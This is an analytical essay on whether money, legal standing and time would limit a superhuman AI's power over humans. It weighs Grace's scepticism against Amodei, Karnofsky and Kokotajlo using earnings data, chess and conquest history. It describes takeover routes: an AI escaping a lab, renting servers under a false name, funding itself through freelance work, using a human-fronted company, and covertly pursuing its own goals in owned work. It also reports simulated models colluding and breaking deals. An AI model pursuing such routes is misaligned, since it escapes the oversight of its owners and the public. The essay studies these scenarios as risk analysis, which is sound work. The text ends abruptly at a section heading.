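# Do money, legal standing and time limit the power a superhuman AI could gain over humans?

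## The argument and the terms it needs

A superhuman AI is one that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, such as research, programming, planning and persuasion. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much power over people such a system could gain. Some expect it to end up in control of the future because it would out-think everyone who opposed it. Others argue that its power would not match its intelligence because, like a person who wants influence, it would have to earn money, would need legal standing to own things and sign contracts, and would have to wait for the world to respond.

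The dispute is about how much power an AI could gain. Whether it would want power is a separate question with a large literature, so we can assume here that the AI wants power and makes plans to gain it. How far the AI surpasses people matters more, because an argument that holds for a system slightly better than the best human may fail for one that is vastly better.

### Intelligence and power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith uses "intelligence" to mean a loose cluster of mental abilities: planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. He deliberately leaves out "achieving objectives". The omission matters because defining intelligence as the ability to get what one wants would make a more intelligent AI more powerful by definition, which would settle the dispute without any investigation.

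Power is the ability to achieve one's aims in the world, including against opposition. Carlsmith uses the word slightly differently, to mean the type of thing that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. Money, computers and loyal staff fit that description, but they are better called resources. Resources are whatever an agent needs to act, including energy, equipment, information, permissions and other people's help. An agent can have many resources or few, however intelligent it is.

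The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, likewise split intelligence into capability and power. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control in a world with advanced AI. A finer division comes from Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, who write an AI's effective power as

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

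where c stands for its cognitive capabilities, a for its autonomy, r for its access to resources, d for the authority that people have delegated to it, k for its coordination with others, and η for the surrounding institutions and controls. They give F no particular form and attach no numbers to it, so the formula is closer to a checklist than to a theory. It does help to show where people disagree. A sceptic thinks that raising c does little while r and d stay near zero. The opposing view is that a high enough c would raise r, d and k by itself, because a clever enough agent finds ways to get money, permission and allies.

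### The argument step by step

The sceptical argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Most of the power that anyone has in a modern society comes from what the society lets them use: pay, property, position and other people's trust.
2. An AI starts out with none of these.
3. It must therefore acquire them by the routes that humans use, such as selling work, trading and winning people over.
4. Those routes are slow, and other people control them.
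5. So intelligence alone does not give an AI power to match.

Katja Grace (2022) gives the clearest statement of most of this argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss.) Grace reconstructs the usual case for such a risk and then looks for gaps in it. The last part of that case is that AI systems could take control of the future from humans, and she finds two ways this could happen, either of which would be enough for the case. The first is rapid destruction, in which AI wipes out humanity through exceptional skill at designing technology or at scheming. This could happen perhaps after a cycle of self-improvement, or because minds only mildly better than ours can reach some highly destructive idea. The second is gradual accrual,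 in which AI systems come to control the future by accumulating power and resources, which they can get more easily than people can on average because they are far more intelligent.

Money, law and time bear most directly on the gradual accrual of power, because it happens through the economy. They also bear on rapid destruction, though less obviously. Making a weapon takes labor, materials and a facility, and an AI without a laboratory would need to buy one, borrow one or persuade someone to give it access.

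Grace's objection starts with the source of human power. She compares Alice, a genius of the stone age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture and electronics. He can do this by drawing on knowledge and goods that other people built up over many lifetimes, and on banks, shops and communications that let strangers coordinate. How much he can draw on depends on his position in society, such as whether he has a job, a vote, an audience or, at the extreme, the presidency.

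An AI starts with no place in this society. Getting information may be its smallest problem, since Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing what humanity has written down, and better at coordinating too. But people can refuse to give it pay, property or position. Trust is a particular difficulty because nobody understands these systems well enough to be clear about their values. An employer therefore has some reason to prefer a human, or a human with simpler tools, even where the AI would do the job equally well.

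Grace argues that even if people let the AI take part on equal terms, being smarter would help it less than one might expect. A person twice as smart as anyone else gets a larger share of the same technology that anyone can buy, rather than technology that is twice as good, because any one person adds almost nothing to the total. The natural course for the AI is then to sell its work, so society gets the benefit of the work and the AI gets wages. But it may not even get wages. An AI does not need them to do the work its training prepared it for, so its owner has no evident reason to pay it.

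She expects only that systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human would not destroy the world immediately or amass power as easily as people imagine. She allows that they might still take control in the long run, as they became more powerful, if nothing else about their situation changed.

### Charlotte and David

Grace imagines two people, Charlotte and David. Charlotte is more intelligent, but David has more overall control, meaning more of the other resources that count. Much of the disagreement comes down to Grace's question of which of them will have the greater share of control later.

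Grace distinguishes two theories that could lie behind the usual answer, and calls both questionable. The first is that control leads to more control, so whoever has more now will have an even greater share in future. The second is that intelligence matters more than a head start, so Charlotte ends up with more control than David even though he began with more.

If an AI takes Charlotte's place and humanity takes David's, the two theories favour opposite sides. Humans own the property and hold the offices at the start. If control leads to more control, an AI that begins with nothing should fall further behind. It can overtake humans only if intelligence outweighs their head start. Grace says she knows of no theoretical reason to expect that, and what she has seen of how clever people fare in life does not persuade her either.

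The question doesn't specify how much more intelligent than humans Charlotte is, how long she has, or whether there is only one of her.

### The reply

Those who expect AI to overcome the constraints argue that comparing it to a clever person is misleading, because an AI thinks faster, its operators can copy it, and the copies may act together. Most of them do not claim that it could do without resources.

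Three terms are needed to state this properly. Compute is the computing hardware and running time that an AI needs in order to operate at all. An instance is one running copy of an AI model. The model itself is a large file of numbers, so whoever holds the file can start as many instances as their compute allows, all with the same skills. Running cost is what it costs to keep one instance working for an hour. If a machine rents for $20 an hour and runs ten instances, the running cost is $2, and an instance whose work sells for $3 an hour leaves $1 over, which could go towards more compute. An instance whose work sells for $1.50 cannot pay for itself, however clever it is. (The prices are invented.)

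Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes the whole reply in his definition of "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Such an AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Its developer could use the computing resources that trained it to run millions of instances. Each would absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and they could work on unrelated tasks or together, as human colleagues do. He thinks these instances would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. Amodei stipulates these abilities for a future system rather than measuring them, and he adds that the response time of the physical world, or of the software the AI interacts with, may limit their speed.

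This changes the comparison between Alice and Bob. Alice is weak because she is alone, but a million instances that can read each other's work are not alone. Carlsmith similarly argues that the most powerful human actors are groups, such as countries and corporations, and that non-human agents can form groups too. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity through numbers alone, even if each were no cleverer than a person.

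Grace's own essay allows for this. She writes that greater intelligence will probably not achieve the kinds of things a society achieves unless the AI is itself on the scale of a society. She also treats the total amount of AI thinking as an open empirical question. She thinks AI systems that together are slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. So she and her opponents are closer in principle than they first appear, and they differ over how much AI thinking there will be, how soon, and how much of it will serve the AI's own ends.

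Another reply is that an AI need not earn its resources at all. Carlsmith argues that people who want a vaccine, a Senate seat or a billion dollars will be inclined to use a visibly useful system despite the risks. In his view, using it will give it real influence, and rivals who don't use it will fall behind. If he is right, the weak point in the sceptical argument is the claim that an AI has to gain power the way humans do.

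The constraints still exist, because millions of AI instances need a great deal of compute, and in Amodei's picture somebody owns that compute. Which constraints apply depends heavily on whether the owner controls the AI.

### Three starting positions

An owned AI works for a company or person who supplies its compute and keeps what it earns. For example, an advertising agency might run a model to write its copy. Running costs and legal standing hardly limit such an AI, because its owner pays the bills and signs the contracts. For the same reason, the AI accumulates nothing and the owner can switch it off. If the work goes well, the agency gains money and influence, while the AI gains only what it can get without its owner noticing. Grace imagines a system that writes advertising material which meets the requirements and also slightly furthers the system's own goals.

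An unowned AI runs outside anyone's control and has to obtain its own compute and money. For example, a copy that has escaped from a laboratory might rent servers under a false name and pay for them by doing freelance programming. An unowned AI keeps everything it earns, but it has to pay its running costs every hour and has no legal identity with which to open a bank account. If its money runs out, it stops running unless it can find compute that it doesn't have to pay for.

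The AI-run company lies between these. It is a legal entity whose assets AI manages, with or without human owners. An example is an online shop whose founder has given a model control of the bank account, suppliers and pricing and no longer checks on it. A company is a legal person, meaning a human or entity that can legally own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The AI has no such status itself, but it can use the company's by managing it. An AI-run company is also easier to find than a fugitive AI on rented servers, since a company ordinarily has a registration, a tax bill and creditors who know its address.

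An AI can move from one position to another. If an owned AI copies itself to outside servers, the copy running there is unowned. An unowned AI with some savings might pay a person to set up a company for it.

### What "limit" can mean

A constraint may slow an AI's gains, cap them, or give people power over the AI. The example of Charlotte and David, with made-up numbers, shows that these effects have very different consequences. David has a constant 1,000 units of resources, while Charlotte starts with 1 unit and doubles her holdings every year. Without constraints, she passes him after ten years, when she has 1,024 units.

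Now suppose she has to wait for deliveries, test results and court dates, so each doubling takes two years. She still passes him, but only after twenty years. The delay may help David a lot if he uses the time. Grace thinks a long period with only a modest amount of advanced AI would improve humanity's chances of controlling a slow-moving grab for power.

A cap stops growth at a fixed level. If Charlotte's line of business cannot absorb more than 100 units, she grows at full speed for between six and seven years and then stops, with a tenth of what David has. More time would not help her, but another line of business would, so a cap on one way of making money limits her power only if her other options are capped too.

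With a hold, Charlotte may grow as quickly as she likes, but her bank will freeze her account if David asks, or he can cut off the electricity her computers use. She could have 500 units one day and nothing the next. A hold is potentially the strongest of the limits, but it also depends the most on David, who has to notice what is happening and be willing and still able to act. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that limits on an AI's access need continuing enforcement, and that the initial restrictions don't fully show what boundaries it will face later. They also note that an AI may have more technical access than it is formally permitted, and that it may influence the person who has the right to decide.

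One constraint can act in more than one of these ways. For example, having to rent compute slows an unowned AI down, because the AI must earn the rent before it can expand, and also gives the compute's owner leverage over the AI. David can also rise above 1,000 units, because most of what Charlotte produces goes to him if she is an owned AI.

Each of the following sections takes one constraint, or one supposed way around it, and considers whether the constraint limits an AI in any of these three senses, by slowing its gains, capping them, or giving people leverage over it.

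## How much power intelligence buys among humans

The sceptical argument depends on the claim that being clever gets a person only a little more power than others have. Most of the evidence for this claim concerns pay and jobs, which are easier to measure than power.

### Income and office

About two people in a hundred have an IQ of 130 or higher. Grace reports that people with an IQ of 130 apparently earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. The extra income is useful, but it doesn't give them much power over other people.

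Her other evidence is looser. Elected representatives are apparently only slightly smarter than average. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, does not have major influence in the world. Many people who become very successful through mental ability, such as writers and comedians, do so by displaying it. Engineers and scientists, who use theirs to make choices about the world, less often become rich and famous. Grace acknowledges that this last pattern may just reflect which fields give most of their rewards to a few winners.

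In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman reproduce figures that Dal Bó and colleagues compiled from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. The scores average about 5, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 2.

| Swedish men working as | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
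|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average chief executive of a large company scores higher than about 80% of men, and the average doctor scores higher than about 88%. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean, but leaders score far lower than that.

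But the same figures are compatible with ability mattering quite a lot. If the scores of large-company chief executives follow the same bell curve as everyone else's, but shifted up by 0.85 standard deviations, a man two standard deviations above average (equivalent to an IQ of 130) is about five and a half times as likely to run a large company as an average man. If one average man in 1,000 runs a large company (an invented figure), about one in 180 of these very able men does too, so nearly all of them still do something else.

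Some men who would have run a company well will have preferred another career, such as medicine, so the table reflects both what ability can achieve and what able people choose to do. Companies might also do better with cleverer chief executives than the ones they hire. Barak and Edelman doubt this, because firms that pay their chief executives so much have good reason to choose well.

A reader of Grace's essay objects that studies usually measure only up to an IQ of about 130, while most very high earners probably score above that. The Swedish averages don't suggest that company chiefs in general score that high. But those averages include the chiefs of every firm with at least 250 employees, so they are weak evidence about the few people who control the largest firms.

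### Where the power comes from instead

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) rejects defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, a definition Carlsmith also avoids, because it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people clearly aren't the most intelligent. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he heads as legitimate.

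This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he claims that developers now make AI smarter by training it on particular valuable tasks, such as coding, and that skill at those tasks is not strongly correlated with power.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a historical example in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025), an essay in his newsletter Understanding AI. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped the United States build the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing helped Britain read encrypted German messages. None of them gained significant political power. Their work strengthened Roosevelt, Truman and Churchill, who easily kept control of the war effort, though Lee considers them less intelligent than Fermi or Turing. The scientists'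 ideas were useless until a government enriched the uranium and intercepted the messages. An owned AI that designed a weapon for a government would be in much the same position as Fermi.

The careers of Fermi and Turing are good evidence that brilliance doesn't automatically bring power. They are weaker evidence about how much power a brilliant person could get by wanting it above all else, because neither man was trying to take over his country. A reader of Patel's post argues that gaining extreme power depends on charisma, risk tolerance and the desire for power as well as intelligence, but that intelligence can still be a strong factor. The same reader asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

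### One genius and a hundred thousand workers

Grace's comparison of a stone-age genius with an average modern American, described above, suggests that most of a person's power comes from their society. She uses the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, to estimate how much more an organisation can do than one person. The project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, who was legendary for his cleverness. Grace finds it plausible that it would have taken twice as much labour without a few particular people, but she thinks they were more likely to be the people running it than the scientists.

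Suppose the project took three years. An AI that did the work of 1,000 people would have added 1% to the workforce and, if the work could be divided perfectly, finished the project about eleven days sooner. Working alone, it would have needed 300 years. A million instances that each did one person's work would have needed less than four months. These sums treat the whole project as mental work, which it was not, but they show how much the number of copies matters compared with how clever each copy is.

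Grace notes an exception to this in a footnote. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Humanity as a whole then can't solve one either, and the first AI that does will have outdone all of humanity despite being only a little better than the best mathematician. So a slightly superhuman AI might get far ahead where success depends on a single insight, such as the idea for a weapon that is hard to think of but easy to make, though not where success takes a great deal of labour.

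Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does, because smarter societies save more and cooperate better. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. The national correlation is weaker support for Jones's explanation than it looks, since rich countries can also pay for the schooling and nutrition that raise test scores. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalist competition, rather than one AI to out-think everyone.

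The reader who asked about the president replies that this should not reassure anyone, because a single AI that can copy itself is already a group. Humans can't be copied, so the careers of individual geniuses are weaker evidence of how much power an AI could gain. Lee's point about resources still holds, because even a thousand copies of von Neumann would have needed the government's uranium.

### Limits on prediction and knowledge

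Barak and Edelman have a more general reason for expecting intelligence to bring little power that doesn't depend on there being only one AI. They distinguish short-term from long-term goals. A bridge design serves a short-term goal, because engineers can evaluate it before anyone builds the bridge. A strategy for making a company dominant over ten years serves a long-term goal, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

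Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach. Sophisticated weather models are much more accurate than simple rules over a few days, but their advantage shrinks over longer periods until they do no better than a seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same pattern in markets, politics and war, which involve many people who are hard to predict. Extra intelligence would then help most with forecasts over intermediate periods. Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI would have a large advantage over a human as an engineer, but little or none as a chief executive.

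They add that the humans in such a contest would have AI too. For example, a firm with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers might compete against one run entirely by AI. An AI that wanted control would have to beat opponents like the first firm, rather than today's unaided humans.

Jobs may not divide up the way this argument requires. One reader of the essay points out that mathematicians pursue programmes whose value stays unclear for many years, while many executives look no further than the next quarter. If so, the Swedish table does not compare long-term thinkers with short-term ones. Another reader notes that an AI needs to find only one elaborate strategy that works, so the argument would have to rule out all of them.

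Unpredictability also matters less to an agent that can make many small bets and adjust as it goes. Suppose an AI has a 55% chance of winning each contest in a series with equal stakes. It can't predict any single result, but it has about an 82% chance of winning more than half of 100 contests, and a more than 99.9% chance of winning more than half of 1,000. A human career may contain only a few dozen large decisions, so luck can outweigh a small edge in judgement. An AI could make far more decisions, provided that others keep letting it compete and that no single loss ruins it.

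In an earlier essay, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023), Lee argues that an AI's power is limited by the knowledge it can get. He accepts that AI may eventually surpass humans at almost every cognitive task, but rejects the stronger thesis that a single system will master so many tasks so quickly that it can take over. A physics student who has reached the frontier after reading twenty textbooks won't gain a superhuman grasp of physics by reading another 180, since they mostly repeat what she knows. Going further takes experiments, such as Thomas Edison's trials of 1,600 materials in his search for a good light-bulb filament.

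Much of the useful knowledge in an economy is also private. Lee borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because the knowledge they needed was scattered among millions of people. Rocket companies know most about rockets, and armies and their suppliers know most about weapons and are unlikely to share that knowledge with a rogue AI. Lee therefore expects many AIs with different strengths and owners, in an economy not too different from today's.

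Lee put part of this argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* he was criticising. Bostrom acknowledged the difficulty but answered that a smarter designer could choose designs that need little testing, much as Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them. A reader argued instead that even an AI no cleverer than a human would look like a super-genius if it ran hundreds of times faster and in millions of copies. Lee agreed that a million fast AIs could design a rocket much sooner than a human team, but said somebody would still have to build and test it.

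Privately held knowledge is an obstacle for an unowned AI. It is a much smaller obstacle for an AI that the rocket company has installed, because that AI may have access to more of the firm's files than any single employee does.

### Whether the human range is too narrow

A common objection to all the evidence from careers is that humans are nearly identical in ability. If human ability covers only a small part of the possible range, the differences among people may bring little power even though ability far beyond the human range would bring a great deal. Similarly, a study of adults between 170 and 175 centimetres tall would find little link between height and success at basketball.

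Grace replies that the range of human ability is often wide, and gives chess as an example. Chess players measure skill in Elo points, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. She puts the best human players about 2,000 points above the worst. Using estimates for random play from an online forum, she puts amateurs between 400 and 2,800 points above a player who moves at random. Computers took about four decades to cross the human range, from amateur level in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

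The wide spread of chess ratings counts against the claim that humans are close together at everything, but it is a poor guide to the spread of general intelligence, which is what the income figures are about. People differ at chess largely because some have studied it for years and others haven't.

Chess also shows what can happen above the range. When Lee wrote in 2023, the program Stockfish had a rating of 3,545 and the best human, Magnus Carlsen, had 2,839. By the standard Elo formula, a player who is D points weaker can expect to score

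1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

of the available points. With a gap of 706, Carlsen would score less than 2%. That gap is only about a third as wide as Grace's human range, and it is enough to decide almost every game.

Lee thinks chess is a bad model for power because both players see the whole board and start with equal armies, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A player who starts with a king and one pawn will lose to any competent opponent with a full set, and an unowned AI would be in that player's position. A human can also easily hold their own against a chess program by running another copy of it and playing its moves. Lee therefore asks whether the best AI will become dramatically smarter than humans who take advice from the second-best AI. He thinks rival laboratories will catch up within months. This defence requires an advising AI that is nearly as good as the attacker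 and actually works for the people it advises.

### Small forces that toppled empires

In another essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo collects three historical cases in which a tiny group with few resources defeated opponents who seemed to have every advantage.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon to conquer an empire of several million people. (Macmillan's textbook section *Spanish Conquest in the New World* gives 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon.) He took the Aztec emperor hostage, lost the capital, Tenochtitlán, in an uprising, and retook it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He ambushed the emperor Atahualpa, who had some forty thousand men nearby and felt he had little to fear, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of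 the Aztec and Inca Empires*. In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped plan the seizure of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. He had completed the plan by 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo, who stresses that he is not a historian, thinks better technology is only part of the explanation. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He suggests that the other factor was cunning in strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had gained from experience. The Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. He argues that an AI would need only a similar edge over its opponents, not godlike technology.

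Critics attribute much of the success to disease. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives smallpox, which killed thousands in Tenochtitlán in 1521, as much weight as Spanish arms and strategy. Kokotajlo replied to readers who raised this point that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed their emperor and fled the city. He added that it also struck Cortés's local allies, and that Afonso had no such help from disease. He also suggested a weaker conclusion, that a moderate advantage combined with general chaos lets a tiny group dominate a much larger region.

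Allies are harder to discount, and Kokotajlo himself calls them crucial. At the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, many from cities that resented Aztec rule. It would be more accurate to say that he took over one side of a local war than that 500 men beat an empire. Kokotajlo describes a parallel case for AI, in which a human faction with AI advisers defeats a faction without them and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

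These cases are evidence against one of the two theories in Grace's story of Charlotte and David, that whoever has more control now will have an even greater share of it later. They give less support to the other theory, that intelligence outweighs a head start, because nobody thinks the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs. Kokotajlo has to assume that greater intelligence would give an AI the advantages that experience gave Cortés. That is plausible for skills an AI can learn from books or simulations, but less plausible for judging which promises a particular king will believe.

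One of his readers also asked why small forces don't topple states today, and suggested that powerful countries might punish the attempt, a protection the Aztecs didn't have.

### An AI far outside the human range

Grace's figures, which come to between $200 and $617 a year in earnings for each IQ point, can't be extrapolated to a much smarter AI. IQ measures a person's rank among other people, and on the usual bell curve the top-ranked person out of eight billion would score about 195. An IQ of 300 therefore doesn't correspond to any amount of ability, so it is meaningless to calculate that an AI with that IQ would earn $40,000 to $123,000 a year more than an average person. The relationship between IQ and earnings also may not stay linear at higher scores.

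Looking at particular tasks is more informative. Grace asks how much room each task leaves for improvement above the human level, which she calls headroom. Tic-tac-toe has none, since competent adults already play it perfectly, and predicting the weather much further ahead probably has little. Work limited by people's thinking speed has plenty. Contests may too, because beating an opponent is valuable however good both sides already are. Power-seeking consists largely of contests, so she expects AI could beat humans at much of it, though when every side has AI, a better attack soon meets a better defence.

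Barak and Edelman think that individual ability stopped being the bottleneck long ago. Humans with much the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors have raised world output perhaps 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution, by accumulating and sharing knowledge. Barak and Edelman compare this with a result in computer science: above a certain threshold of complexity, all general-purpose computers can perform the same computations, given enough time and memory. On this view, minds much better than ours would differ from a large, well-organised group of humans mainly in how many resources they had. But the result ignores speed, and an AI that did in a day what a large organisation does in ten years would have an enormous advantage.

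Studies of chief executives and politicians can't settle how much power an AI far more capable than any person could gain, because no human career resembles its situation. They do make it unlikely that one AI slightly cleverer than the cleverest person, with no copies and no allies, would gain much power quickly. For a far more capable AI, the better comparison is with organisations and armies, whose members think but also need pay, equipment and supplies. Cortés got most of his soldiers from people who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. An AI without an owner would have to find similar allies or pay for what it needs.

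## Earning money by selling work and trading

An AI that has to pay for what it needs must first have money, but an owned AI's pay goes to its owner, however good the work is. Grace argues that this gives less reason to expect AI systems to build up power step by step. The owner may spend the profit on running more instances of the AI, but those work for the owner too.

An unowned AI can keep its pay in practice, though the law may not treat the money as its own. How fast it can grow depends on how much money is left after it pays for compute.

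### Running cost and price

Take an AI that costs c dollars an hour to run and sells an hour of its work for p dollars. Each hour it sells pays for p/c further hours. If it finds a buyer for every hour and spends all its income on compute once a month, a fleet of N instances grows after t months to

N × (p/c)^t

instances. With c = $2 and p = $20, the fleet grows tenfold every month, so one instance becomes a million in half a year. If rival AIs push the price down to $2.20, the fleet grows by 10% a month, or about threefold in a year. (These prices are illustrative.) The AI is equally capable in both cases.

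Growth at the higher price could not last long, even without rivals. A million instances working around the clock would have 720 million hours to sell each month, as many as 4.5 million people working 160 hours each. Clients of Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms, spend roughly $4 billion a year there. Ten thousand instances selling every hour at $20 would take in $1.7 billion a year. A hundred thousand would need sales of more than four times what all clients spend on the platform. Long before reaching that number, the AI would have to cut its price to find buyers.

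An AI that rents its machines by the month also pays for the hours it doesn't sell. If it charges $20 an hour, it breaks even by selling one hour in ten, but at $2.20 it has to sell ten hours in eleven, so a few days with few sales can put it out of business.

Late payment causes a similar problem. If clients pay after 30 days, an instance that costs $2 an hour needs $1,440 to keep running until its first income arrives. The Paypers explains in a report on Bank of Bots, a company that lends to AI agents, that an agent without capital stops when its prepaid wallet is empty, even if profitable jobs are waiting. The company's first borrower applied for the loan and signed the agreement by itself, though a human operator had to pass the identity checks. Credit of this kind lets an AI survive a gap between jobs, but it can't sustain an AI whose work sells for less than the AI costs to run.

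### Competition among AI sellers

The price falls because rivals can copy their AIs too. As long as an hour of work sells for more than it costs to produce, anyone with a comparable model can profit by renting more compute and charging slightly less. Human labour markets adjust more slowly. If lawyers' fees double, it takes years to train more lawyers, whereas the supply of AI work can grow as fast as someone can find the hardware.

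Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made this argument in a 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*, and at book length in *The Age of Em* (2016). His workers are emulations, software copies of particular human brains. He compares their situation to the one Thomas Malthus described, in which the population grows until wages buy only what a worker needs to survive. An emulation needs things such as hardware and energy, so its wages would fall to the cost of those. This would happen even if most of the people whose brains were copied refused to work for so little, because copies of a few capable people who accepted could fill the jobs.

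Hanson expects the emulations' economy to double in size perhaps every month or so, with much of the gain going to people who own capital, including ordinary humans. His argument implies a limit on what each instance can earn above its costs, but it gives little reason to doubt that AI systems could produce an enormous amount in total. A population of AIs could do most of the world's work even if each one barely covered its costs.

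More recent economic models reach a similar result without emulations. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find that wages can rise for a while as machines take over some tasks, but collapse if machines can eventually do all of them. Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), argues that once compute is abundant, a person's pay will depend on the cost of the compute that could replace them. Both papers are about human wages, but the same reasoning applies to an AI selling its work, because clients have no reason to pay it more than the price of an equivalent machine.

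The cost of running an AI may also rise toward the price its work sells for. If many AI sellers want more hardware at once, the hardware's owners can raise the rent and may end up with most of the profit. An unowned AI that rents its compute is vulnerable to this, since the hardware's owner gains from its success whether or not the owner knows the customer is an unowned AI.

Some evidence from Upwork suggests that AI makes buyers care more about price. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Education, job history, client ratings and other signs of a freelancer's skill became about 7.8% less useful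 for predicting who would be hired, while the hourly rate became more useful.

Work that involves AI has also become cheaper per contract. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while the average revenue from each fell by 13%. Total revenue from these contracts therefore grew by about 65%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work than others. However, these sellers are mostly people using AI. Huxiu reports that experienced freelancers who can take responsibility for a complicated result have done well, and clients may be reluctant to accept an anonymous AI in that role.

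How far prices fall depends partly on how many sellers are equally good. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests models on 122 long professional tasks. The top six models come from five companies, and the best solves 56 tasks while the sixth solves 50. A client choosing among those six would have little reason to pay much more for the best one.

Sellers could try to escape this by agreeing not to undercut each other. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, simulated a year in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and finished with the most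 money. This is weak evidence that AI sellers would fail to keep prices up, because it comes from a single simulation and the models came from three different developers. Copies of one model might keep to an agreement better.

### When a superhuman AI keeps an edge

Competition pushes the price down to the next-best seller's cost, which may be higher than the AI's own. If the AI's cost is c and the rival's cost for the same work is c′, the AI can charge just under c′ and grow its fleet by a factor of nearly c′/c each month. For example, if rivals need $6 of compute for work that the AI does with $2, the AI can still almost triple its fleet each month.

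Such differences exist today among models of similar ability. On the Snorkel AI tasks, GPT-6 Astra wrote 5.1 million tokens (the fragments of text that models produce) and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 21.5 million, although they solved nearly the same number of tasks. This gap suggests that one seller could be much more efficient than another, although the difference in cost is not fourfold because developers charge different prices per token.

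An AI that can do something no rival can do at all is in a stronger position, because the price depends on what the work is worth to the buyer. For a new drug or chip design, that might be billions of dollars. This case matters most for a superhuman AI, because being superhuman gives it no pricing power if several rivals are superhuman too.

The length of the lead then matters a great deal. In three months, a fleet that grows tenfold each month becomes a thousand times larger, while one that grows 10% each month becomes about a third larger. Lee, as described above, expects rival laboratories to catch up within months. The AI would also have to sell its unique work without attracting attention, which would be hard with something like a cure for a common cancer because people would question a stranger who offered one.

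### What an hour cost in 2026

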